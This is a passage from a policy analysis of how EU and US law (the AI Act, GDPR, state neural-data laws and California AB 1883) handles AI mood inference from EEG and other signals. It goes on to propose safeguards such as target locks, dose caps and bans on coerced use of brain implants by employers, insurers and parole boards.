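Whether the ban covers an EEG headband depends on what counts as biometric data. The ban itself does not mention biometric data, but the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system does, and the Commission interprets the ban as applying only to systems that use it. The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and brain waves seem to fit that definition easily.

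The AI Act's preamble creates some doubt about whether EEG counts as biometric data, because it ties the term to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification, and a few minutes of EEG from a cheap headband might not do that. But the AI Act's own definition leaves out the words about identification, and its preamble lists emotion recognition among the uses of biometric data. EEG, heart rate and tone of voice therefore probably all count, though a court could still apply the GDPR's narrower definition.

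The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret emotions broadly and the exceptions narrowly. A call centre may not track its staff's anger through their voices, and an employer may not use the medical exception to monitor general stress or burnout. But analysing only the words in someone's messages does not count as using biometric data, so the ban does not cover it.

Fatigue also falls outside it, because the preamble treats fatigue as a physical state, like pain. The haulage company could therefore use the headband to detect drowsy drivers, but adding an irritability score would make the same headband unlawful. This is a useful legal barrier to function creep, because a change in the software's output counts as a change in use. However, an inspector would have to examine the software to notice the change.

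If the company used the fatigue scores to allocate shifts, it would probably be using a high-risk system. An insurer or a shop that used AI to infer customers' emotions probably would be too. The Act allows high-risk systems but requires risk management, good data and human oversight.

The bans on manipulation and emotion recognition have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI inside products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as emotion recognition, and to no later than August 2028 for AI inside products. In December 2025 it proposed that the high-risk duties should no longer apply directly to medical devices, leaving device law to cover them. Neither proposal would weaken the ban on emotion recognition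 at work.

### The GDPR's limit on new purposes

The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation is the closest thing to a general legal rule against function creep. Organisations may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes.

To judge compatibility, an organisation has to consider how closely the purposes are linked, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards exist. Suppose the haulage company collected EEG data to warn drowsy drivers and now wants to use them to choose whom to promote. The purposes are only weakly linked, the drivers depend on the company for their income, the data may reveal health problems, and the consequences are serious, so the new use would probably be incompatible.

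The principle protects drivers less if the company tells them on the first day that it will use the scores for both safety and promotion, because there is then no new purpose to forbid. The company would still need a legal basis and have to treat the drivers fairly. Consent would be a poor basis, because European regulators doubt that workers can usually refuse an employer freely. But the company might rely on its own business interests instead, and the question would then be whether its use of the scores was proportionate.

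The GDPR gives medical researchers more freedom to reuse data such as hospital recordings, because it generally treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of collection, subject to safeguards. It is less clear how far this helps a company that describes product development as research.

The GDPR applies to personal data whatever their source, so it covers a mood score attached to a named driver whether the score comes from a headband, a watch or a microphone. It gives the strictest protection to special categories of data, including health data. A score that suggests depression would probably qualify, but one for ordinary cheerfulness might not. The GDPR regulates only data, so if the stimulating headband delivered a fixed current and kept no personal record, the GDPR would not apply to the current.

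### US neural-data laws

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. In testimony to Vermont legislators, *Protections and Rights of Neurotechnology Advancements*, Collins (2026) said that medical privacy law generally protects data from an implant, while wearables face little or no regulation. Several states have tried to fill part of the gap. Pluribus News counted five state laws before Delaware's governor signed a sixth.

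| State | Signals covered | Main protection | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado (2024) | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Consent before processing | Tied to data used, or meant to be used, for identification |
| California (2024) | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Right to limit some uses | Excludes data inferred from non-neural information |
| Montana (2025) | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Express consent | Excludes physical effects such as breathing rate |
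| Connecticut (2025) | Brain and spinal cord only | Consent before processing | Leaves out the nerves in the rest of the body |
| Vermont (2026) | Not defined | Six neurological rights | No duties or penalties |
| Delaware (2026) | Neural data and some inferences | Consent, and use limited to what is necessary | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Collins (2026), in *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, reports that the Colorado bill passed the state's House by 61 votes to 1 and its Senate by 34 to 0. An employer that already knows who is wearing each headband could argue that the law's wording on identification excludes its recordings, because it doesn't need them to identify anyone. Connecticut's narrower definition of neural data would probably miss a wristband that reads muscle signals, like Meta's.

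Workers often have even less protection than these definitions suggest. Colorado and Connecticut exclude people acting as employees from their definition of a consumer. California's privacy law covers employees, but mostly gives them rights to information, deletion and limits on use. Employers can still keep the data for some purposes.

Vermont's law is the only one of the six that addresses changing the brain as well as recording it. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises rights to protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity and from unauthorised changes to mental functions critical to personality. An earlier version, the Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026), also defined "consciousness bypass" as stimulation that manipulates brain activity without the person's awareness. Legislators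 dropped its definitions before passing the final text, and a state advisory council must suggest new ones by 15 January 2027.

Other states have considered going further. Cooley's *Your brain, their rules* (2026) counts nine bills on neural data introduced in six states in the first six weeks of 2026. One Illinois bill would forbid employers from making neurotechnology a condition of employment, pay or benefits, and would apply directly to the haulage company.

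The same bill would stop health insurers from demanding neural data, but they could still consider favourable data that a customer volunteered. That exception would recreate the problem of the stress-score discount.

### The same mood from a pulse or a voice

Suppose the haulage company wants to know which drivers are irritable. It could use EEG headbands, watches that measure the pulse, or microphones in the cab. Each could give the same driver the same label, and each could be wrong. Under California's privacy law, the EEG recordings are neural data and therefore sensitive, while a label inferred from the driver's voice is personal information but not neural data.

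Nerves control sweating and help set the heart rate, so lawyers could argue that a sensor on the skin measures the nervous system indirectly. Montana's law largely prevents this argument by excluding the "downstream physical effects" of neural activity, and the Illinois bill does the same.

Legislators had a reason to limit what counts as neural data. Speech, typing and walking all depend on the nervous system, so a law without some exclusion could apply to almost everything people do. But the exclusion also leaves out the sensors that employers can most easily use to monitor mood.

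Technology designed to score workers' empathy is already in use. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for Kaiser Permanente and has struggled with such technology because her voice is hoarse. It uses no brain sensor, so a law limited to nervous-system data would not help her.

California has since taken a better approach for workplaces. Assembly Bill 1883 would prohibit employers from using AI tools that monitor a worker's emotional state or collect neural data, as HR Dive reported when the legislature passed it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill's definition of neural data has the usual exclusion for inferences from other signals, but this matters less here because the separate ban on monitoring emotions does not depend on a brain recording. Merchant (2026), in *California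 just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a ban on using AI to surveil or predict workers' emotional states, which matches the bill.

California's ban is stricter than the EU's on safety monitoring. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance of employees*, employers may still monitor workers for safety, but only with tools outside the prohibited group. An AI headband that used EEG to detect drowsy drivers would therefore seem to be banned in California and allowed in the EU. California may have given up some safety for a simpler rule, although cameras can also detect tired drivers. The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, which could be small for a large employer unless the state counts each worker or use separately.

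By contrast, Delaware's privacy law will from January 2027 treat an inference as sensitive if someone uses it to reveal a sensitive category of information, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*. If software used a pulse reading to label someone as having depression, that label would probably qualify because mental health conditions are a sensitive category, but a label such as "irritable" might not.

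Delaware will also regulate some uses of profiles in decisions about jobs, insurance, education and criminal justice. A company that gives another organisation a report for such a decision must first sign a contract with it. If the decision goes against the person, the recipient must tell them, describe the data it used and usually offer a human review. These rules protect employees too, but they apply when one organisation gives a report to another, so an employer that produced and used its own mood scores might avoid them.

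At the federal level, three Democratic senators introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, in September 2025. It would order a study and, according to Inside Privacy, require the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy to issue guidance on federal agencies' use of certain neurotechnology. Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Senators Propose "MIND Act" to Study and Recommend National Standards* (2025) explains that the FTC would examine neural data and related data that can reveal emotional or psychological states. That would include data from a watch or a microphone. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* lists the bill as in committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

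### Which rules reach which problem

The table compares how far each set of rules would apply to the hypothetical company and the organisations that use its products.

| Rules | Collecting data | Inferring mood | Changing the target | Coercing use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device review | Mainly as it affects safety and performance | Yes, if treatment depends on the estimate | Yes for manufacturers, mostly not for doctors | No |
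| FDA wellness policy | No review | No review if claims stay non-medical | Implants and electrical stimulators do not qualify | No |
| EU device law, including Annex XVI | Mainly as it affects safety and performance | Yes for medical products | Yes for manufacturers; national rules for doctors | No |
| EU AI Act | Partly, through duties on high-risk systems | Banned at work and in education, with exceptions; high-risk elsewhere | If the technique is manipulative and harmful, or the system is high-risk | Only indirectly |
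| GDPR | Yes | Yes, from any signal linked to a person | Only the use of personal data | Partly, because consent must be free |
| US state neural-data laws | Yes, but definitions vary | Usually only from neural data; Delaware goes further | No enforceable rule; Vermont recognises a right | Generally no; the Illinois bill would cover employers |
| California's AB 1883 | Bans AI tools that collect workers' neural data | Bans AI monitoring of workers' emotions | No | Partly, by banning the tools at work |

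## Which safeguards would limit AI-mediated mood control?

The safeguards that would probably do the most to limit mood control are a lock that lets only the patient and the clinician change the mood a device is set to produce, and a ban on making jobs, insurance or release from prison depend on wearing one. Rules about data help less, because a worker can lose shifts over a mood score that the company never stored or sold. Mood implants are still experimental, so the evidence for most safeguards comes from other devices and from how institutions have behaved.

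### Sensors and data

The simplest protection is to process the signal on the device and send out as little data as possible. A drowsiness headband could analyse a driver's EEG itself, buzz when he starts to nod off, and discard the recording. Signatories of the European Brain Council's 2025 charter commit to protecting data through methods such as "local data storage and edge computing" (processing on or near the device).

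Drowsiness warnings in new EU cars already have to work in much this way. But processing data on the device protects the driver only if the resulting score also stays on the device. An employer who receives the label "irritable" every afternoon can track the driver's mood without seeing any brain data.

Deleting recordings immediately would be worse for patients than for drivers. Sarah's doctors needed days of recordings to find her biomarker, and would need new ones to check whether it had drifted. For implants, it makes more sense to store recordings locally and let the patient approve each transfer to the clinic.

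Deletion on request is only a partial safeguard. The European Brain Council's charter exempts data that researchers have already used and shared after anonymising, pseudonymising or minimising them. Pseudonymised data carry a code instead of a name, so someone with the key can still identify the person. Mass General Brigham's *Protecting Brain Data* describes neural data as often harder to de-identify than other health information. The exemption is understandable, because researchers can't recall every copy of a published dataset, but some recordings will still exist after the wearer withdraws consent. Deleting a recording also doesn't remove what an AI model has already learned from it.

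Limits on reuse would address function creep more directly. Lost Coast Outpost's *Would You Trust Your Boss With Data About Your Brain* (2026) describes a California bill to prohibit the sale of sensitive personal information, including neural data. According to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed what appears to be the same bill, calling its "categorical ban" "a step too far". A ban on sales would not stop an employer from using scores it had collected itself.

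### The estimate

A company should have to show that its mood estimate works for the people it will score and in the setting where it will be used. The UN Secretary-General wants independent scientists to check this before courts rely on neurotechnology. For a workplace headset, the equivalent would be a test during ordinary shifts on employees whose data was not used to develop the model, with separate error rates for groups whose signals are harder to read. The smartwatch stress scores that did not match most students' own reports would probably fail this test.

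Applying the same standard to implants could harm patients. Researchers found Sarah's biomarker in her alone, and a rule requiring proof across a population would have denied her the treatment. For a personal biomarker, the sensible test is whether the signal still matches the patient's own ratings months later.

People also need a way to challenge a score. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) cites the legal scholar Brandon Garrett, who argues that due process matters when automated systems make decisions that seriously affect people without giving them a real chance to get an explanation or object. California has put part of this idea into law for workers with Senate Bill 947, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).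 If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

A second check can help a lot if it is independent. In the earlier example of 1,000 workers, the system flagged 230 people, of whom only 40 were in distress. Suppose a nurse who has not seen the scores interviews all 230, and is right about 80% of those in distress and 80% of the others. She would confirm 32 of the correct flags and 38 of the false ones, raising the share of flags that are correct from 17% to 46%. Eight people in distress would no longer be flagged. A manager who had already seen the scores might just agree with them,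 which would make the improvement much smaller.

SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal, so a company that used mood scores only to allocate shifts might avoid it. Deleting the data also makes scores hard to contest, because a driver can't show that a score was wrong without the recording. One compromise is to let the driver keep an encrypted copy on his own phone for a few weeks, though his employer might then press him to hand it over.

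### The target

Only the patient and the clinician, acting together, should be able to change the target of a mood implant. The implant could reject any new target unless the clinician had authorised it and the patient had confirmed it with an object held against the body. The NeuroPace implant already responds to a magnet, so such confirmation is technically realistic. This would prevent a manufacturer or hospital manager with network access from changing the target alone.

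The lock would also have to cover the software that scores mood and the limits on current, since changing either can alter the dose even if the target stays the same. It would need to compare the dose after each update with the dose the patient first agreed to. If the rules allowed each update to raise the daily dose by up to 5% over the previous version, five updates could raise it by 28%.

The lock would make treatment less convenient for patients and sometimes less safe. Someone who lives far from a specialist hospital may want remote adjustments, and a dangerous fault may need an immediate response. A manufacturer could still be allowed to lower a harmful dose remotely but need the patient's approval to raise it. But a company could misuse even that power in a dispute over fees, so it should have to report every use to a regulator.

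Any new purpose should require fresh consent. The European Brain Council's charter partly covers this by committing its signatories to get the user's explicit opt-in for software and hardware updates, but it does not specify what happens to a user who declines. A patient who fears a relapse can use the right to refuse only if it includes continued support for the version she already has. That support would be expensive for manufacturers, and old software can become harder to protect against hackers.

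*Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain-Computer Interfaces*, by Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues, calls for EU law to distinguish therapeutic techniques from enhancing ones. This would give regulators a clear point at which to demand a new review. But the distinction is difficult to apply to mood, because someone recovering from depression may pass through many settings between misery and unusual cheerfulness. Consent for a specific purpose works better when mood changes gradually, because a patient who agreed to treatment for depression has not agreed to treatment for irritability, whether or not irritability counts as an illness.

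### Dose limits and logs

Capping the stimulation current reduces the harm from a bad mood target. The table shows where mood would settle under the hypothetical controller described earlier, with and without a 0.6 mA cap. As before, each milliampere raises mood by 10 points.

| Mood without stimulation | Target 50, no cap | Target 60, no cap | Target 50, capped | Target 60, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
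| 40 (low) | 45 | 50 | 45 | 46 |
| 20 (severe episode) | 35 | 40 | 26 | 26 |

For a patient whose mood is only a little low, the cap makes the higher target almost pointless. But in a severe episode, it leaves her at 26 when she could have reached 35. If she agrees, a clinician could narrow this gap by raising the cap for a few days.

Sarah's treatment had a daily limit of this kind. She probably reached it on most days, so making the detector twice as sensitive would hardly have changed her dose.

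An opinion piece in MedCity News argues that companies should treat the rules governing stimulation as safety-critical, with testing and logs like those in aviation or pharmaceuticals. A useful log would show the patient, in plain language, how much stimulation she received each day and who changed the target, the scoring or the limits.

The log would also create a daily record of her worst moods, which an insurer or a court might want. Keeping two logs would be safer. Inspectors could see the history of the settings, while the record of her moods stayed with her and her clinic. Some patients may not want to see their own mood record, since constant information about an illness can make people feel less in control of it.

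### An off switch when judgement fails

The wearer should hold an off switch that nobody else can disable, unlike the magnet for the epilepsy implant.

Patients with a right to stop stimulation may end a treatment that is working, because depression can make everything seem hopeless. Stimulation can also make a patient manic and unwilling to reduce it. Mania is easier to handle, because a right to stop stimulation does not include a right to keep a particular dose. The clinician can lower the current, as doctors have done for manic patients with Parkinson's disease.

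The depressed patient's switch could work immediately and alert someone she had chosen while she was well. She could also write an advance directive, which sets out how doctors should treat her if she loses the capacity to decide. It might ask them to restart stimulation if she becomes suicidal. Without a directive, doctors should need the same legal authority to override her as to give her drugs against her will.

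Letting patients switch off their own implants carries a risk. The DeepAxtiv patient's symptoms eased when her doctors switched the stimulation back on, so a mistaken decision to stop may often be reversible, but a patient could die by suicide before treatment resumes. Some patients might therefore want an implant that they cannot switch off on a bad day. If such implants were offered, however, a parole board could ask for them as well. A reasonable compromise would be a short delay before the device shuts down, chosen by the patient and limited by law to perhaps a few hours, though nobody yet knows how many relapses or suicides it would prevent.

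### Rules for institutions

An off switch does little to protect someone who would lose her job for using it. Employers, schools, insurers and courts should therefore not be allowed to make a job, a school place, an insurance policy or release from custody depend on using a device. California has taken a small step in this direction with Assembly Bill 1331, which forbids employers from requiring a worker to have an implant that collects or transmits data, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026). The ban might not protect a worker like the hypothetical Sarah, who already has an implant and whose employer insists that she keep it on.

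Giving people ownership of their neural data would be a poor substitute for a ban. Stanford Law School's article on digital thoughts warns that treating the data as a transferable asset could make it normal to exchange them for a job or insurance. A ban would disadvantage some customers who would happily share a stress score for a cheaper policy. It would also need a narrow exception for jobs where fatigue can kill people.

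Treatment should be separate from punishment. A prisoner's doctor should answer to the patient and not to the prison, and a parole board should decide on release without knowing whether the prisoner has accepted a device. The Michigan case shows why, because John Doe agreed to brain surgery partly to look cooperative. Under this rule, a prisoner whose implant had made him less violent could still cite his conduct, but not the implant itself, as a reason for release.

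Some proposals would require a new review whenever a device enters a new setting. According to Nexithon Technologies, RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations favour testing the use case rather than the device when brain-computer interfaces are meant for healthy people. Their report drew on nine interviews with researchers and company staff, followed by a Brussels workshop on seven scenarios. Interviews and a workshop are enough to find gaps in the rules, but they can't show that such reviews prevent harm.

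A change in who makes decisions with a device would be a better trigger for review than each new clinic or user. For example, a review would be required when a haulage company starts using a meditation headband to allocate shifts. Reviewing a device for every new clinic or user would needlessly delay treatment. Because this rule would rely on the company to report the change, independent auditors would also need the power to inspect devices in use. The European Brain Council's charter calls for "robust auditing" but does not specify who should do it or pay for it.

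Patients also need support if a manufacturer fails. The European Brain Council wants companies to make spare parts and technical information available at the end of a product's life. Open Knowledge Foundation's *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026) would add a right to repair devices and to transfer a trained neural profile to new hardware. The profile is what a system has learned about one person's signals. Transferring it could spare someone like Sarah another ten days of recordings, but only if the new implant could record from the same place in the brain.

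A levy on each implant could pay for this support. As a hypothetical example, if one maker in five failed and supporting each stranded patient cost $40,000, a levy of $8,000 would cover the expected cost. That would add roughly a tenth to the price of DBS equipment and surgery that Nautilus reported in 2018. The levy would be hardest on small companies, which may be the ones developing treatments for rare conditions.

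### Should the law regulate neural data or their use?

Nearly all of these proposals are affected by a dispute over whether laws should regulate neural data by use or by source. In October 2026 José Muñoz argued in The Transmitter for regulating by use. He thinks this would protect the people who provide the data without halting basic research. US states define neural data differently, which makes it hard for laboratories to know what they may collect and share. Stanford Law School's *What Are Neural Data* (2024) warned that the first laws, in California and Colorado, could also leave regulators unsure what they could do without provoking legal challenges.

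The best argument for Muñoz's position is that people can infer moods from many other signals. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, considers protection for neural data necessary but far from sufficient, because AI can infer much about mental activity from other data. He criticises definitions that leave out nerves beyond the brain and spinal cord, but thinks widening them would not solve the larger problem. Pintarelli and Oxley (2025), in *Beyond neural data*, also want protection from inferences across technologies. Thomas Oxley runs the implant maker Synchron, which might benefit from rules that do not single out brain devices, but that does not make the argument wrong.

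Supporters of a special category reply that brain recordings need protection before anyone knows how they will be used. The neurologist Pauzauskie (2024) counted at least 30 consumer devices that collected medical-grade EEG or similar data without the strict protection given to patients' data. A recording can also reveal more as software improves. Category rules are also easier to enforce, because an inspector can see that a headband has electrodes but has to examine a company's decisions to find out what it does with the scores.

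Other experts question whether new rules are necessary. At a panel described in Digital Watch's *Neurotechnology and privacy*, Damien Eke pointed out that laws such as the GDPR do not explicitly mention neural data, and warned that questionable research could move to countries with weaker oversight. The legal researcher Petra Zandonella answered that the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights is already broad enough, and that a new right to mental privacy could create legal uncertainty. The panellists struggled to define neural data, which gives some support to Zandonella and Muñoz.

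The two approaches can work together. A Council of Europe draft sets general rules for neural data and further limits for particular uses, such as marketing and law enforcement. California's Assembly Bill 1883, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), likewise has one rule on collecting neural data and another on inferring emotions.

For mood control, a rule on how data is used matters more than a rule on what is collected, because an employer can easily switch from an EEG headset to a microphone. A rule on collection is still worth having because regulators will miss some harmful uses. But neither rule would cover a stimulator that collects no data, so stimulation needs separate rules on who may change or require it.

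### Charters, seals and toolkits

Voluntary schemes can move faster than legislation, and the European Brain Council's charter is in some respects better than many laws. It counts information obtained indirectly from heart rate, eye changes and skin conductance as neural data. Its signatories also commit to preventing the use of implants to improve healthy people's abilities until safety standards exist and Europeans broadly agree that this would not lead to discrimination.

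The charter is not binding, however, and much of its wording is soft. For example, signatories promise transparency about the evidence for their claims "to the extent possible". They also commit to preventing surveillance or evaluation of a person "without prior consent", a condition an employer could nominally meet with a signed form. The charter is aimed mainly at people who develop, study or regulate neurotechnology, not at the organisations that buy it.

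The council is now turning the charter into a voluntary label. International Brain Initiative's *EBC introduces the Seal of Responsible Neurotechnologies* describes a mark for medical, non-medical and research products, with standards above the legal minimum. A few selected organisations will first test the criteria and assessment method, so nobody can yet judge how strict the seal will be. It could help if hospitals refused to buy products without it and the council publicly withdrew it from companies that broke their promises. The council's members include industry partners as well as patients and scientists, which gives it useful expertise but also makes independent assessors important.

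The International Brain Initiative, a network of brain research projects, is preparing a toolkit to help researchers, companies and ethics committees with everyday decisions about using AI to process brain data. Its *Operationalizing Responsible AI Processing of Brain Data* (2026) reports on a July workshop in Germany, where specialists in neuroscience, AI, ethics and law used a modified Delphi method, in which experts revise their recommendations over several rounds. The organisers planned to circulate a first draft of the toolkit to the initiative's ethics group in September, before a wider consultation. The toolkit could be valuable to a laboratory that wants to behave well but doesn't know how, though it is unlikely to restrain an employer who wants mood scores.

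### An employer's stress headset

Suppose a warehouse company in California gives its staff EEG headsets that estimate stress, and managers use the scores to decide who gets overtime. AB 1883's ban on inferring emotions would protect these workers, and it would still apply if the company switched to watches or cameras. AB 1883 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Barnes & Thornburg. Processing the signals on the headset would not help if managers still received the scores, and a consent form would not help workers who needed the overtime.

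The company's strongest defence may be the law's wording on safety. AB 1883 lets employers use a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" in the ban. Barnes & Thornburg read this as allowing only safety tools that are not in the prohibited group. But a court could decide that the condition applies only to the words after "otherwise". The company could then argue that its tool ensures safety because stressed workers cause accidents. An earlier version, analysed for the California State Assembly, expressly excluded AI that infers emotions from the safety exception, but the final law omits that clearer wording.

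Enforcement is another weak point. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* notes that amendments removed workers' right to sue, leaving enforcement to the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor. The law also exempts some work under federal aviation, space and defence requirements. A company could also relabel its stress score as "readiness", which might escape enforcement if no inspector checks how the software calculates it.

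### An implant whose vendor widens its target

A company might sell an approved implant for severe depression, then three years later offer an "emotional balance" update that also responds to signs of irritability. Many patients would welcome it, and some of their families would welcome it even more.

The main protections are the lock on the target, consent for the named purpose, and continued support for the old version. A patient could read what the update was for, see how it would have changed her dose over the past month, and decline it without losing anything. If she accepted, the cap would limit how far the device could go, and the log would let her check that it had stayed within that limit. Data rules would help little, because the company might never move her recordings off the implant.

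The lock would not stop a change that the patient and the doctor both approved. She might sincerely want the change because her husband complains about her temper, and her doctor might agree. That could be a good decision or the start of treatment for someone else's comfort, and doctors can't use a technical safeguard to determine which. The doctor could at least speak to her alone, try the new setting for a few weeks, then return to the old one and ask her again whether she wants the change.

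### A parole offer

In the last case, a parole board offers a violent offender release two years early if he accepts an implant that suppresses rage. Technical safeguards would give him almost no protection. He and the prison doctor could both approve the target, so the lock would open. He could switch the implant off, but doing so would send him back to prison. A log would make his position worse if his probation officer could read it.

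Only separating treatment from punishment would make a real difference, because the parole board could not then make the offer, and his device's records would stay out of his parole file.

The rule would not remove all the pressure on prisoners to accept an implant. Prisoners might come to believe that the board favours men with implants, and a board member might guess who has one. A hospital that detains people under mental-health law could describe the same arrangement as treatment. The rule could also keep a man who wanted the implant, and whom it would have made safe to release, in prison for two more years because the board was not allowed to consider it.
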